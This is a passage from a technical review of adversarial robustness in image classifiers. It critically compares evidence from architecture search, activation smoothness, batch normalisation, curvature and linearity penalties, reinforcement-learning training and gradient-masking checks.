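The design kept its lead on three other datasets, but Mok and colleagues tested it there with only FGSM and PGD. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the accuracy of adversarially trained AdvRush fell only from 96.5% to 91.1% under 20 steps of PGD, while ResNet-18 fell from 92.1% to 69.5%. They suggest that a robust design may be nearly enough on an easy dataset. Such a small drop at a budget of 8 could also come from gradient masking, and testing with AutoAttack would help determine whether it does.

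### Penalty strength and network size

If low curvature caused the improvement, a stronger penalty should help more, at least up to a point. Mok and colleagues ran the search with five penalty strengths.

| Penalty strength γ | Weights (millions) | Ordinary training: FGSM | Adversarial training: PGD, 20 steps | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 47.5% | 52.7% | 49.1% |
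| 0.005 | 4.2 | 56.6% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 48.5% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 50.8% | 53.7% | 49.1% |

Increasing $\gamma$ a hundredfold leaves AutoAttack accuracy where it started, with a small peak in between. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, and the peak may be chance. Mok and colleagues take the flat results as a sign that the method doesn't need careful tuning, but one would equally expect flat results if the penalty mattered little. A run with $\gamma=0$ and everything else unchanged would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

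Network size predicts the results about as well as the penalty does. As a comparison, Mok and colleagues also searched for designs by training the supernet adversarially, and this produced six much weaker cells. Lined up with the other cells from the DARTS search space, they give this pattern:

| Cells | Weights (millions) | PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Six from the adversarially trained supernet | 2.1–3.0 | 46.2–48.8% |
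| DARTS | 3.3 | 50.5% |
| PDARTS | 3.4 | 51.3% |
| Five from AdvRush | 3.7–4.2 | 52.7–53.7% |

Mok and colleagues report that the robust cells have more separable convolutions and fewer operations without weights, such as pooling and skip connections, and so tend to be larger. ResNet-18 is much larger than any of these networks and less robust, so size can't explain differences between families. Within this search space, though, the penalty may have worked by steering the search away from pooling.

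Mok and colleagues also don't report a curvature figure for any finished network. They show that the penalty term fell further in the AdvRush supernet than in the DARTS supernet, and they plot the loss of the finished AdvRush and PDARTS networks, where AdvRush looks smoother after both kinds of training. Their plots use one direction normal to the decision boundary and one random direction, which makes them more relevant to an attack than Pang and colleagues' plots, which use two random directions, but they still show only a few slices of the loss.

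### DARTS and PDARTS in both studies

The two studies' results for DARTS differ less than their conclusions do. Pang and colleagues found DARTS weak after ordinary training but about as robust as the hand-designed networks after adversarial training. Mok and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the robustness of DARTS fell between that of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Their one-step attack (FGSM) on ordinarily trained networks also showed no weakness in DARTS, but Devaguptapu and colleagues had already found that FGSM fails to reveal the weakness of searched networks.

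PDARTS has a deeper and narrower cell than DARTS and is more robust in every column of Mok and colleagues' main comparison, which fits Pang and colleagues' advice to increase depth. But the cell that AdvRush repeats most often has a depth of 2 and a width of $4c$, the shallowest and widest shape possible, and the AdvRush design has four skip connections to PDARTS's three. By Pang and colleagues' account, AdvRush should be among the easiest designs to attack, yet it is more robust than both PDARTS and DARTS. Mok and colleagues compared twelve designs and found no clear relationship between robustness and the width or depth of the cell.

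The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because a shape could be weak after ordinary training and strong after adversarial training. Both are also consistent with a simpler explanation that neither study was designed to test, which is that more convolutions make a network harder to attack. Pang and colleagues' variants improved when convolutions replaced skip connections, and Mok and colleagues' best cells had many convolutions. In Guo and colleagues' survey, designs with more convolutions also tended to do better.

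### Searches for small gradients

Other searches have targeted gradient size directly. *HERCULES* (2026) describes RACL as adding a term that approximates the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. In Mok and colleagues' tests, RACL scored 47.6% under AutoAttack, slightly less than PDARTS, whose search had no robustness target.

Hosseini, Yang and Xie, in *DSRNA* (2021), reported larger gains. One version of their search maximises a certified bound, a distance within which no attack can change the prediction. Another uses the size of the Jacobian, which Jung and colleagues also measured. If $J_k$ is the Jacobian's row for class $k$, then for a small change $d$

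$$|f_k(x+d)-f_k(x)|\approx|J_k\cdot d|\le\|J_k\|_q\,\|d\|_p,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

so a design with small rows limits how far an attacker can move the scores to first order. For attacks that limit each colour value, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, which gives the summed gradient from the earlier discussion of input size. The search rewards designs for which the average of this norm, over classes and pictures, is small.

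On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian version reached 59.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.1% for RobNet-free. This gap reflects both design and training, because Hosseini and colleagues trained RobNet-free adversarially but trained their own designs with a penalty on the Jacobian. PC-DARTS-ADV is a fairer comparison because it is a searched network of the same size that they trained with the same penalty. It scored 55.3%, so the design accounts for about 4 points.

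That is still a sizeable effect, though some of the figures need checking. Hosseini and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy without attack for the Jacobian design, whereas adversarial training lowered AdvRush's by 10 points. They don't make clear whether the 97.5% and the 59.1% come from the same trained weights. The certificates don't resolve this, because on CIFAR-10 they average about 1.2 on the 0–255 scale, well below the attack budget of 8.

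*HERCULES* also mentions a newer benchmark that records ordinary and robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks from the NAS-Bench-201 search space. Measuring curvature and gradient size on those networks would separate the two properties better than any of these searches has done.

### Activation functions

Changing the activation function alters a network's smoothness without changing its connections or number of weights. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the input gradient can change abruptly when the image changes slightly. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth approximations and trained ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose by 0.9 points.

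Part of the improvement came from better training. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU when the network computed its answers and used the smooth version only to compute gradients during training. The finished network still had ReLU's kinks, but its robust accuracy rose by nearly 4 points. The smoother gradients led to stronger adversarial examples during training and better weight updates on them.

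This result fits Pang and colleagues' mechanism, but with the opposite consequence. If smooth gradients make PGD more effective, they help the defender during adversarial training, which runs PGD at every step. A smooth activation should also help the attacker at test time, but the networks with smooth activations were still more robust.

An activation can be too smooth for the best adversarial robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* finds that the best value for an activation's largest second derivative, its sharpest bend, is between 4 and 10 across several architectures, datasets and training methods. The largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, two common smooth activations, and unbounded for ReLU. The paper's best activations are therefore smooth, but bend at least five times as sharply as GELU.

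The paper's explanation is that too little curvature limits what the network can express, while too much leads training to sharper minima that generalise poorly to new adversarial examples. A normalised measure of the loss Hessian's diagonal is lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. Sharpness describes how the loss changes with the weights, so this evidence concerns parameter smoothness. It doesn't show that the robust networks have a smoother loss around each picture, or smaller input gradients.

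### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is the component that best matches Pang and colleagues' description of an easily trained, easily attacked design. It rescales each channel of a layer's output, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that channel over a batch of examples:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that it makes the loss smoother in the weights. They measured how much the loss and its gradient changed along the training direction, and both changed less with batch normalisation. They also added noise after the normalisation layers to disrupt the stable distributions that many researchers had credited for its success, and the networks still trained quickly.

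Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation on five datasets in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Batch normalisation reduced accuracy by double-digit percentages under small adversarial changes and under random noise. So it makes a network easier to train and smoother with respect to its weights, but also easier to attack.

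Gradient size may explain the last of these effects better than smoothness does. Galloway and colleagues connect their result to a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation makes gradients explode in deep untrained networks. The formula suggests that batch normalisation could also affect gradients after training, when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed and the layer multiplies each channel's gradient by $\gamma/\sigma$. Suppose two channels have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 1 for both. After normalisation, a change of 0.1 in the second channel counts as much as a change of 1 in the first. If later layers use the second channel, an attacker can influence them with a smaller change. The susceptibility to random noise also favours this explanation, since noise doesn't follow a gradient and so a smooth loss wouldn't make it more effective.

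*DisCoPatch* (2025) notes that clean and adversarial examples have different distributions, which makes batch normalisation less effective in adversarial settings. A layer that sees both kinds during adversarial training has to describe them with one mean and one standard deviation, so batch normalisation can weaken the defence as well as change the loss surface. In *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) prove that shrunken estimates of the mean and variance have lower expected error than the usual ones when an attack behaves like sub-Gaussian noise (random noise with few extreme values). Real attackers choose their changes deliberately, so the proof covers a milder threat than PGD.

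*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) argues that batch normalisation also raises privacy risks. If batch normalisation raises both evasion and privacy risks, that would support Pang and colleagues' idea that different attacks have a common cause, though that cause need not be smoothness.

### Width and depth

To support their account, Pang and colleagues cite a result that infinitely wide networks train like linear models, which would make them easy both to train and to attack. This result is about widening a whole network, which is different from widening a cell. Direct tests don't support the idea that wider networks are easier to attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained their CIFAR-10 network and a version with layers a tenth as wide. Under 20 steps of PGD, the narrow network's accuracy was 43.7%, against 45.8% for the wide one. Its ordinary accuracy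 was also lower, at 79.4% against 87.3%.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Boxi Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why widening a network can improve its robust accuracy much less than its ordinary accuracy. With the same training settings, wider networks classify more clean pictures correctly, but their predictions also change more readily under attack. The paper relates this instability to the network's local Lipschitz constant, a measure of gradient size, and shows that a stronger robustness term in training can offset it. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that narrowing or shortening only the last stage of a network can improve robustness. The effect of width therefore depends on where it is added and on the strength of the robustness term in training.

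Training time can also hide the effect of width. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures class stability, roughly the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, in fully connected networks with ordinary training. Stability generally rose with width on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the exceptions to unequal training, since margins keep growing after a network classifies its training data correctly. Narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed only two. When every network trained for seven passes, the trend returned.

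This suggests another way fast training could produce a vulnerable network. If training stops as soon as accuracy is high, the network that learns fastest has the least time to build up a margin. This can't easily explain Pang and colleagues' main comparison, where every network trained for 600 passes, but it could affect any study that stops training at a target accuracy.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) adversarially trains small networks of varying width and depth on 1,000 MNIST digits, with ten runs for each budget. The gap between training and test accuracy did not increase sharply as the networks grew. This removes one possible objection to large robust networks, but a network with a small gap can still have poor robustness.

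Evidence on depth is just as mixed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tests neural networks of five depths that detect intrusions in computer traffic. The deeper ones were easier to fool on average across attacks, budgets and sets of input features, the reverse of what Pang and colleagues found when they deepened DARTS. The paper suggests that extra layers give the attacker "richer gradient pathways to exploit". However, it deepens a network by adding whole layers, which adds computation, whereas Pang and colleagues rewired a fixed number of nodes.

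## Experiments that change the gradients and keep the architecture

Changing a network's wiring or operations also changes its size, its capacity and how fast it trains, so experiments on architecture can't isolate the effect of gradients. Changing only the training comes closer to isolating it. Several groups have trained networks to have a smoother loss around each image, which made them harder to attack. Zou and colleagues trained networks whose input gradients are small and change direction erratically. Those networks resisted PGD, but most of their adversarial examples still existed.

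### A penalty on curvature

Adversarial training makes the loss smoother in the input, even though its objective has no smoothness term. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. The large eigenvalues of the input Hessian, computed at 100 test images, shrank sharply. With a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy changed as follows:

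| Training | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

One step of FGSM caused 62% as many errors as 20 steps of PGD on the ordinary network, and 90% as many after the extra training. The smoother network was therefore easier to search, as Pang and colleagues would expect, but the attacks found far fewer adversarial examples.

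Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly to test whether low curvature causes the robustness. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions $z$ with independent standard normal entries. Sampling many directions would be slow, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so they used one direction in which the loss tends to curve sharply, given by the signs of the input gradient. Their penalty $L_r$ is the squared change in the input gradient over a distance of 1.5 in that direction. Their method, CURE, starts with a normally trained network and adjusts its weights to lower $\ell+\gamma L_r$ for 20 passes. Mok and colleagues later used the unsquared penalty in AdvRush to choose operations rather than to train ordinary weights. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8.

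| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE trains a network to have a smoother loss, and it reaches more than four fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on the loss at adversarial examples. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a smooth loss makes a network vulnerable.

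The robustness also held up fairly well under other attacks. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under SPSA. Like NES, SPSA follows a gradient estimated from the network's scores, so it is a less independent check than Square Attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, 2019) later attacked a published CURE network by targeting each wrong class in turn, and its accuracy fell to 37.6%. That network's ordinary accuracy of 80.8% matches neither network in the table, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the stronger attack's effect. In Croce and Hein's tests, the published WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.5%, about 3 points below the original figure.

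Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how much closer curvature can bring the decision boundary. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic and has to rise by $c$ before the class changes. If $g$ is the gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue and $u$ its direction, the smallest change $r^*$ that succeeds satisfies

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\Big)\le\|r^*\|\le\frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\Big)$$

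With $c=1$, $\|g\|=1$ and $|g\cdot u|=0.5$, the distance to the boundary is between 1 and 2 when the curvature is close to zero, between 0.73 and 1 at curvature 1, and between 0.36 and 0.40 at curvature 10. Both limits also shrink when the gradient gets larger without changing direction, so the calculation puts the boundary farther away for the smoother network only if the gradients are equally large.

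The two limits are equal when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, which Zhao and colleagues' theorem also assumes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 test images. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, so the assumption fits adversarially trained networks much better than ordinary ones.

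### A penalty on departures from a straight line

Curvature at a single picture says little about the loss at the edge of the budget. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

Suppose the loss at a picture is 0.1 and the gradient predicts that a change $\delta$ will raise it by 0.3. If the loss after the change is actually 2.4, the departure at that point is 2.0. It follows directly from the definition that

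$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

so an attack can achieve no more than the rise that the gradient predicts plus the largest departure. Their training method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), lowers both terms. For each batch of pictures it works like this:

1. It starts from a random change $\delta$ within the budget.
2. It takes a few gradient steps on $\delta$ to make the departure from the straight line as large as possible.
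3. It adds $\lambda$ times that departure and $\mu$ times $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|$ to the ordinary loss.
4. It updates the weights to lower the total.

The procedure resembles adversarial training, but its inner step searches for the point where the gradient is most misleading rather than where the loss is highest.

Qin and colleagues targeted misleading gradients because of an experiment in which they adversarially trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps per update. They then attacked each version with a budget of 8, again trying every wrong class.

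| PGD steps in training | No attack | Strongest attack | Typical departure γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | about 0.1 |

Training with one or two steps produced a jagged loss on which a short attack fails, but a strong attack succeeded on every picture. Four steps were enough to prevent this. These networks share an architecture, and the ones with the roughest loss were the weakest, which is the opposite of what Pang and colleagues' account predicts. When Qin and colleagues kept two steps but used them to penalise only the loss's departure from linearity ($\mu=0$), accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.5%.

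The full method did even better. The next table compares four ways of training a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, all with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the changed picture.

| Training | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
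| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training lost 8.2 points of accuracy between the weak attack and the strongest, while LLR lost 3.6. A weak attack estimates robustness more accurately when the loss is closer to linear, because following the gradient misses fewer adversarial examples. All three attacks follow gradients, but AutoAttack later also measured LLR's accuracy at 52.8%, so the figure doesn't depend on misleading gradients.

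On ImageNet with a budget of 4, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack with 2 inner steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30. Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, but the 7-point gap is well outside the sampling error. With a budget of 16, both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack, and LLR's ordinary accuracy was lower, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

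### Why a straight loss is usually a shallow one

LLR penalises the gradient as well as the departure, so its success could come from smaller gradients. Setting $\mu=0$ doesn't settle the question, because Qin and colleagues show that a nearly straight cross-entropy loss already forces the gradient to be small. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, then for every permitted change

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,(\gamma+e)}$$

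where $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the scores. If a change to the picture moves the scores enough to alter the loss noticeably, it also moves them along that curve, unless $p$ is close to zero.

If $p=0.9$ and we ignore $e$, a departure of 10 allows a predicted rise of up to 4.7, while a departure of 0.1 allows at most 0.47. The classifier can therefore come close to a steep, perfectly straight loss, like that of network A in the earlier example, only on pictures it already gets badly wrong.

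Pang and colleagues' mechanism applies when the loss gets smoother and the gradient stays the same size. CURE and LLR can't test that case, because a curvature penalty on a cross-entropy classifier tends to lower both the curvature and the gradient size. They do show that a smooth loss with small gradients throughout the budget, which is the combination people can actually train for, is safer.

Low curvature and small slopes are also tied together inside the network. Srinivas (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, lowers a model's curvature by limiting the curvature and slope of each layer. For two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ with one input and one output each, the chain rule gives

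$$(f_2\circ f_1)''=f_2''\,(f_1')^2+f_2'\,f_1''$$

If two layers each have slope 2 and curvature 1, their combined slope is 4 and their combined curvature is 6. Halving only the slopes reduces the combined slope to 1 and the combined curvature to 2. Srinivas reports much lower curvature, more stable gradients and better robustness than in standard networks, with similar ordinary accuracy. The method replaces the activation with a form of softplus and constrains batch normalisation, so it changes parts of the network as well as the training.

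### Flattening the loss in the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation smooths the loss with respect to the weights, so it is a closer test of trainability. At each training step it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Training then favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights shift.

This can help against evasion because some changes to the weights, like the changes in bias discussed earlier, have the same effect as changes to the picture. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix $A$, a weight change of length $\|Ad\|/\|x\|$ has the same effect as a change $d$ in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture with values near 0.5, $\|x\|$ is about 28, so the common setting $\rho=0.05$ covers changes in the layer's output of length up to 1.4. If $A$ doesn't stretch its input, this corresponds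 to a picture change of length 1.4, not far below the 1.74 that a budget of 8 allows.

Real networks get less protection than this because one weight change applies to a whole batch of pictures and the equivalence fails for convolutional layers. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that sharpness-aware training alone made networks more robust than ordinary training did, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, though adversarial training gave more robustness. Greater smoothness in the weights was therefore associated with more resistance to evasion, whereas Pang and colleagues would predict less.

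### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues produced gradients of the opposite kind by changing the training signal. In their reinforcement learning setup, the network guesses a class for each picture and receives a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the guesses are uniformly random, and the other half are sampled from the network's probabilities. Training raises the probability of rewarded guesses.

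The method amounts to cross-entropy training that skips pictures at random and skips the difficult ones most often. It applies the exact cross-entropy update when the guess is right and no update when the guess is wrong. With ten classes, the chance that a picture contributes is $0.05+0.5p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. That chance is 0.5 when $p=0.9$ and 0.055 when $p=0.01$.

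Zou and colleagues attribute the change in gradients to this randomness. But they also trained for 2,000 passes instead of 100, and only the ordinary networks had a lower learning rate at the end. Any of these differences could have changed the gradients.

The following results are for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. "Hardened" networks also had adversarial training.

| Test | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, hardened | Reinforcement, hardened |
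|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, total length limited to 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, each value limited to 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| AutoAttack, after Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

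Without hardening, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 51 points under one form of PGD and by almost nothing under any other attack. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. Direct PGD therefore failed on at least 47% of the test images even though an adversarial example existed within the same budget.

Zou and colleagues label the last AutoAttack column "Square", but it probably shows the combined result of all the attacks up to that point. The figures for FAB are identical to those for the preceding attack in every row, as expected if each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. If so, Square Attack broke about another 2 per cent of the pictures for both unhardened networks.

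### Checking the budgets

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests use different budgets. A total length of 7 is four times the largest change that a limit of 8/255 per colour value allows. Zou and colleagues also give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 but don't say how they measure it. It can hardly be the same limit, because the ordinary network scores 15.4% under Auto-PGD, the stronger attack, and only 5.0% under plain PGD. The scores look more like those for a limit of about 7/255 per colour value. The fall from 56% to 17% for the reinforcement-trained network may therefore combine a stronger attack with a smaller budget, which makes the PGD figure look even less reliable.

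A geometric check confirms this. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 16/255, the change has a total length of 3.48. Every change within that per-value limit is also within a total length of 3.5, so true accuracy under the 3.5 limit can't be higher than under the 16/255 limit. The table compares the two kinds of limit at four sizes for the unhardened networks.

| Total length limit | Per-value limit that fits inside it | Ordinary: length-limited PGD | Ordinary: per-value PGD | Reinforcement: length-limited PGD | Reinforcement: per-value PGD |
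|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/255 | 53.9% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 4/255 | 25.4% | 47.9% | 70.1% | 49.3% |
| 2.0 | 8/255 | 17.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 15.8% |
| 3.5 | 16/255 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 65.5% | 4.2% |

If both tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy against perturbations with a total length of 3.5 is at most 4.2%, not 65.5%, and the length-limited PGD attack missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the pictures. The attack also missed some on the ordinary network, so it is a poor test of either network's robustness.

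The same problem undermines Zou and colleagues' suggestion that deep networks with skip connections learn smoother, naturally more robust representations. Their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy under the length-limited attack, but their hardened ResNet-18 kept only 28.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 0.0% under a per-value limit of 8, which allows changes at most a quarter as long. Gradients that mislead the attack explain both differences better than robustness does. Zou and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the six-layer network, not on ResNet-18.

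### Two kinds of gradient variability

Zou and colleagues measured the gradients of the two unhardened six-layer networks before and during the attack. Before the attack, the average gradient size was 2.16 for the ordinary network and 1.95 for the reinforcement-trained one, a difference of only 10%. Under small random changes to the picture, the plain variance of the input gradient was lower for the reinforcement-trained network, but the gradient's direction varied more. These two measures of gradient variance rank the networks in opposite orders, so the term doesn't refer to a single cause.

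The differences were larger during the attack. For the ordinary network, the gradient size was about 0.6 and the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8. For the reinforcement-trained network, they were about 0.1 and −0.2, so each step tended to undo a little of the one before. This fits the account of steps that cancel, but it also suggests that shorter steps might make the attack work better. Successive gradients point in opposing directions when an attack keeps stepping over a peak, and this attack used a fixed step length of 0.3. Auto-PGD shortens its steps in that situation. Running the length-limited attack with shorter steps would show how much of the 56% comes from the step size.

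Small gradients can also mislead an attack through rounding, as Croce and Hein found. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the problem to the gap between the two highest scores. With two classes and a gap of 20, the probability of the wrong class is about $2\times10^{-9}$, far below the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-7}$. Dividing the scores by the gap raises that probability to 0.27 and makes the gradient usable again. Yu and colleagues adjust this scaling for each picture and report stronger attacks.

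Rounding is unlikely to be the main problem in Zou and colleagues' networks. Auto-PGD used the same cross-entropy loss and succeeded on most pictures.

The experiment also tests Pang and colleagues' claim about gradient variance across examples, though only indirectly, because the noise comes from random guesses rather than from differences between examples. The guesses make the parameter gradient noisier during training, but the resulting network was hardly more robust under AutoAttack. This gives no sign that a noisy training gradient removes adversarial examples.

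### Adding adversarial training

Reinforcement learning gave a real gain in robustness when Zou and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They used TRADES with single-step adversarial examples and a budget of 3, and gradually increased the weight of the robustness term from 1 to 6. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained reinforcement-learning network kept 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, 13 points more than the adversarially trained ordinary network. On adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, its advantage was 21 points. Misleading gradients can't explain the 21-point advantage, because those attacks don't use the reinforcement-learning network's gradients.

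Zou and colleagues read the result as two layers of defence, with reinforcement learning spoiling the gradients and adversarial training moving the decision boundary away from the images. But reinforcement learning alone added less than half a point under AutoAttack, so the combination would have reached about 20% if the two defences simply added up. It seems more likely that the changed training made the adversarial training work better, perhaps because the network trained on adversarial examples for 20 times as many passes. Adversarially training an ordinary network for 2,000 passes would test this.

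The gain was also much smaller on other datasets. Under the full AutoAttack, the combination led by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-100 images was 45.9%, 12 points below that of the hardened ordinary network.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. They adapted their attacks to these defences and broke six completely and one partially. For example, if a defence included a step with no useful derivative, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

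They listed five warning signs that a defence masks its gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

The reinforcement-trained network shows two of these signs. Adversarial examples from another network succeed far more often than direct PGD does, and raising the length limit from 0.5 to 3.5 lowers accuracy under PGD by less than 6 points. CURE and LLR don't show this pattern. SPSA did worse than PGD against CURE, and five times as many PGD steps made almost no difference. AutoAttack lowered CURE's accuracy only slightly and LLR's not at all.

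Passing these checks doesn't prove a network is robust, since all five signs depend on which attacks someone has tried. The hand-designed networks in Pang and colleagues' comparison need the same checks.

Researchers still design defences around unreliable gradients. Guesmi and Shafique (*DRIFT*, 2025) place several small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier and train them so that the input gradients through different filters point in different directions. They argue that this isn't gradient masking, because every filter is differentiable. They report 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for an ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 4, but the attacker in that test doesn't know about the filters. They also report good results against attackers who do, including ones who average over the filters.

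Their theory doesn't establish that divergent gradients are enough for robustness. It bounds the success of an attack transferred from one filter to another by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which would rule out success when the gradients are perpendicular. But curvature can raise the loss in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, as in network B. An attacker can also average the gradients of several filters. If four filters have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along their sum raises the loss on every filter by half as much, to first order, as a step of the same size aimed at that filter alone. Guesmi and Shafique also train the filters on adversarial examples, which could account for much of the robustness.

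### When small gradients mean safety

A small input gradient can belong to a network that is safe or to one that is only hard to search. Qin and colleagues' inequality shows what separates them. If another class wins, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. No adversarial example can exist within the budget if

$$\ell(x)+\max_\delta|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)<\log 2$$

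Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.05, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.2, and the actual loss never departs from that prediction by more than 0.3. The loss then can't exceed 0.55, so the picture is safe. On a masked network, the loss might also be 0.05 and the predicted rise only 0.01. If the loss reaches 3 somewhere within the budget, it departs from the prediction there by at least 2.94. The masked network has the smaller gradient, but that gradient predicts the loss poorly in the rest of the region.

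Gradient size and curvature at the original image therefore can't distinguish the two networks. The loss's departure from its linear approximation over the whole perturbation budget can, but only if someone finds a point where that departure is large. A search that follows gradients is most likely to fail on networks that mask them. Adversarial examples made on another network provide such points without using the target's gradients.

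## Attacks carried from one network to another

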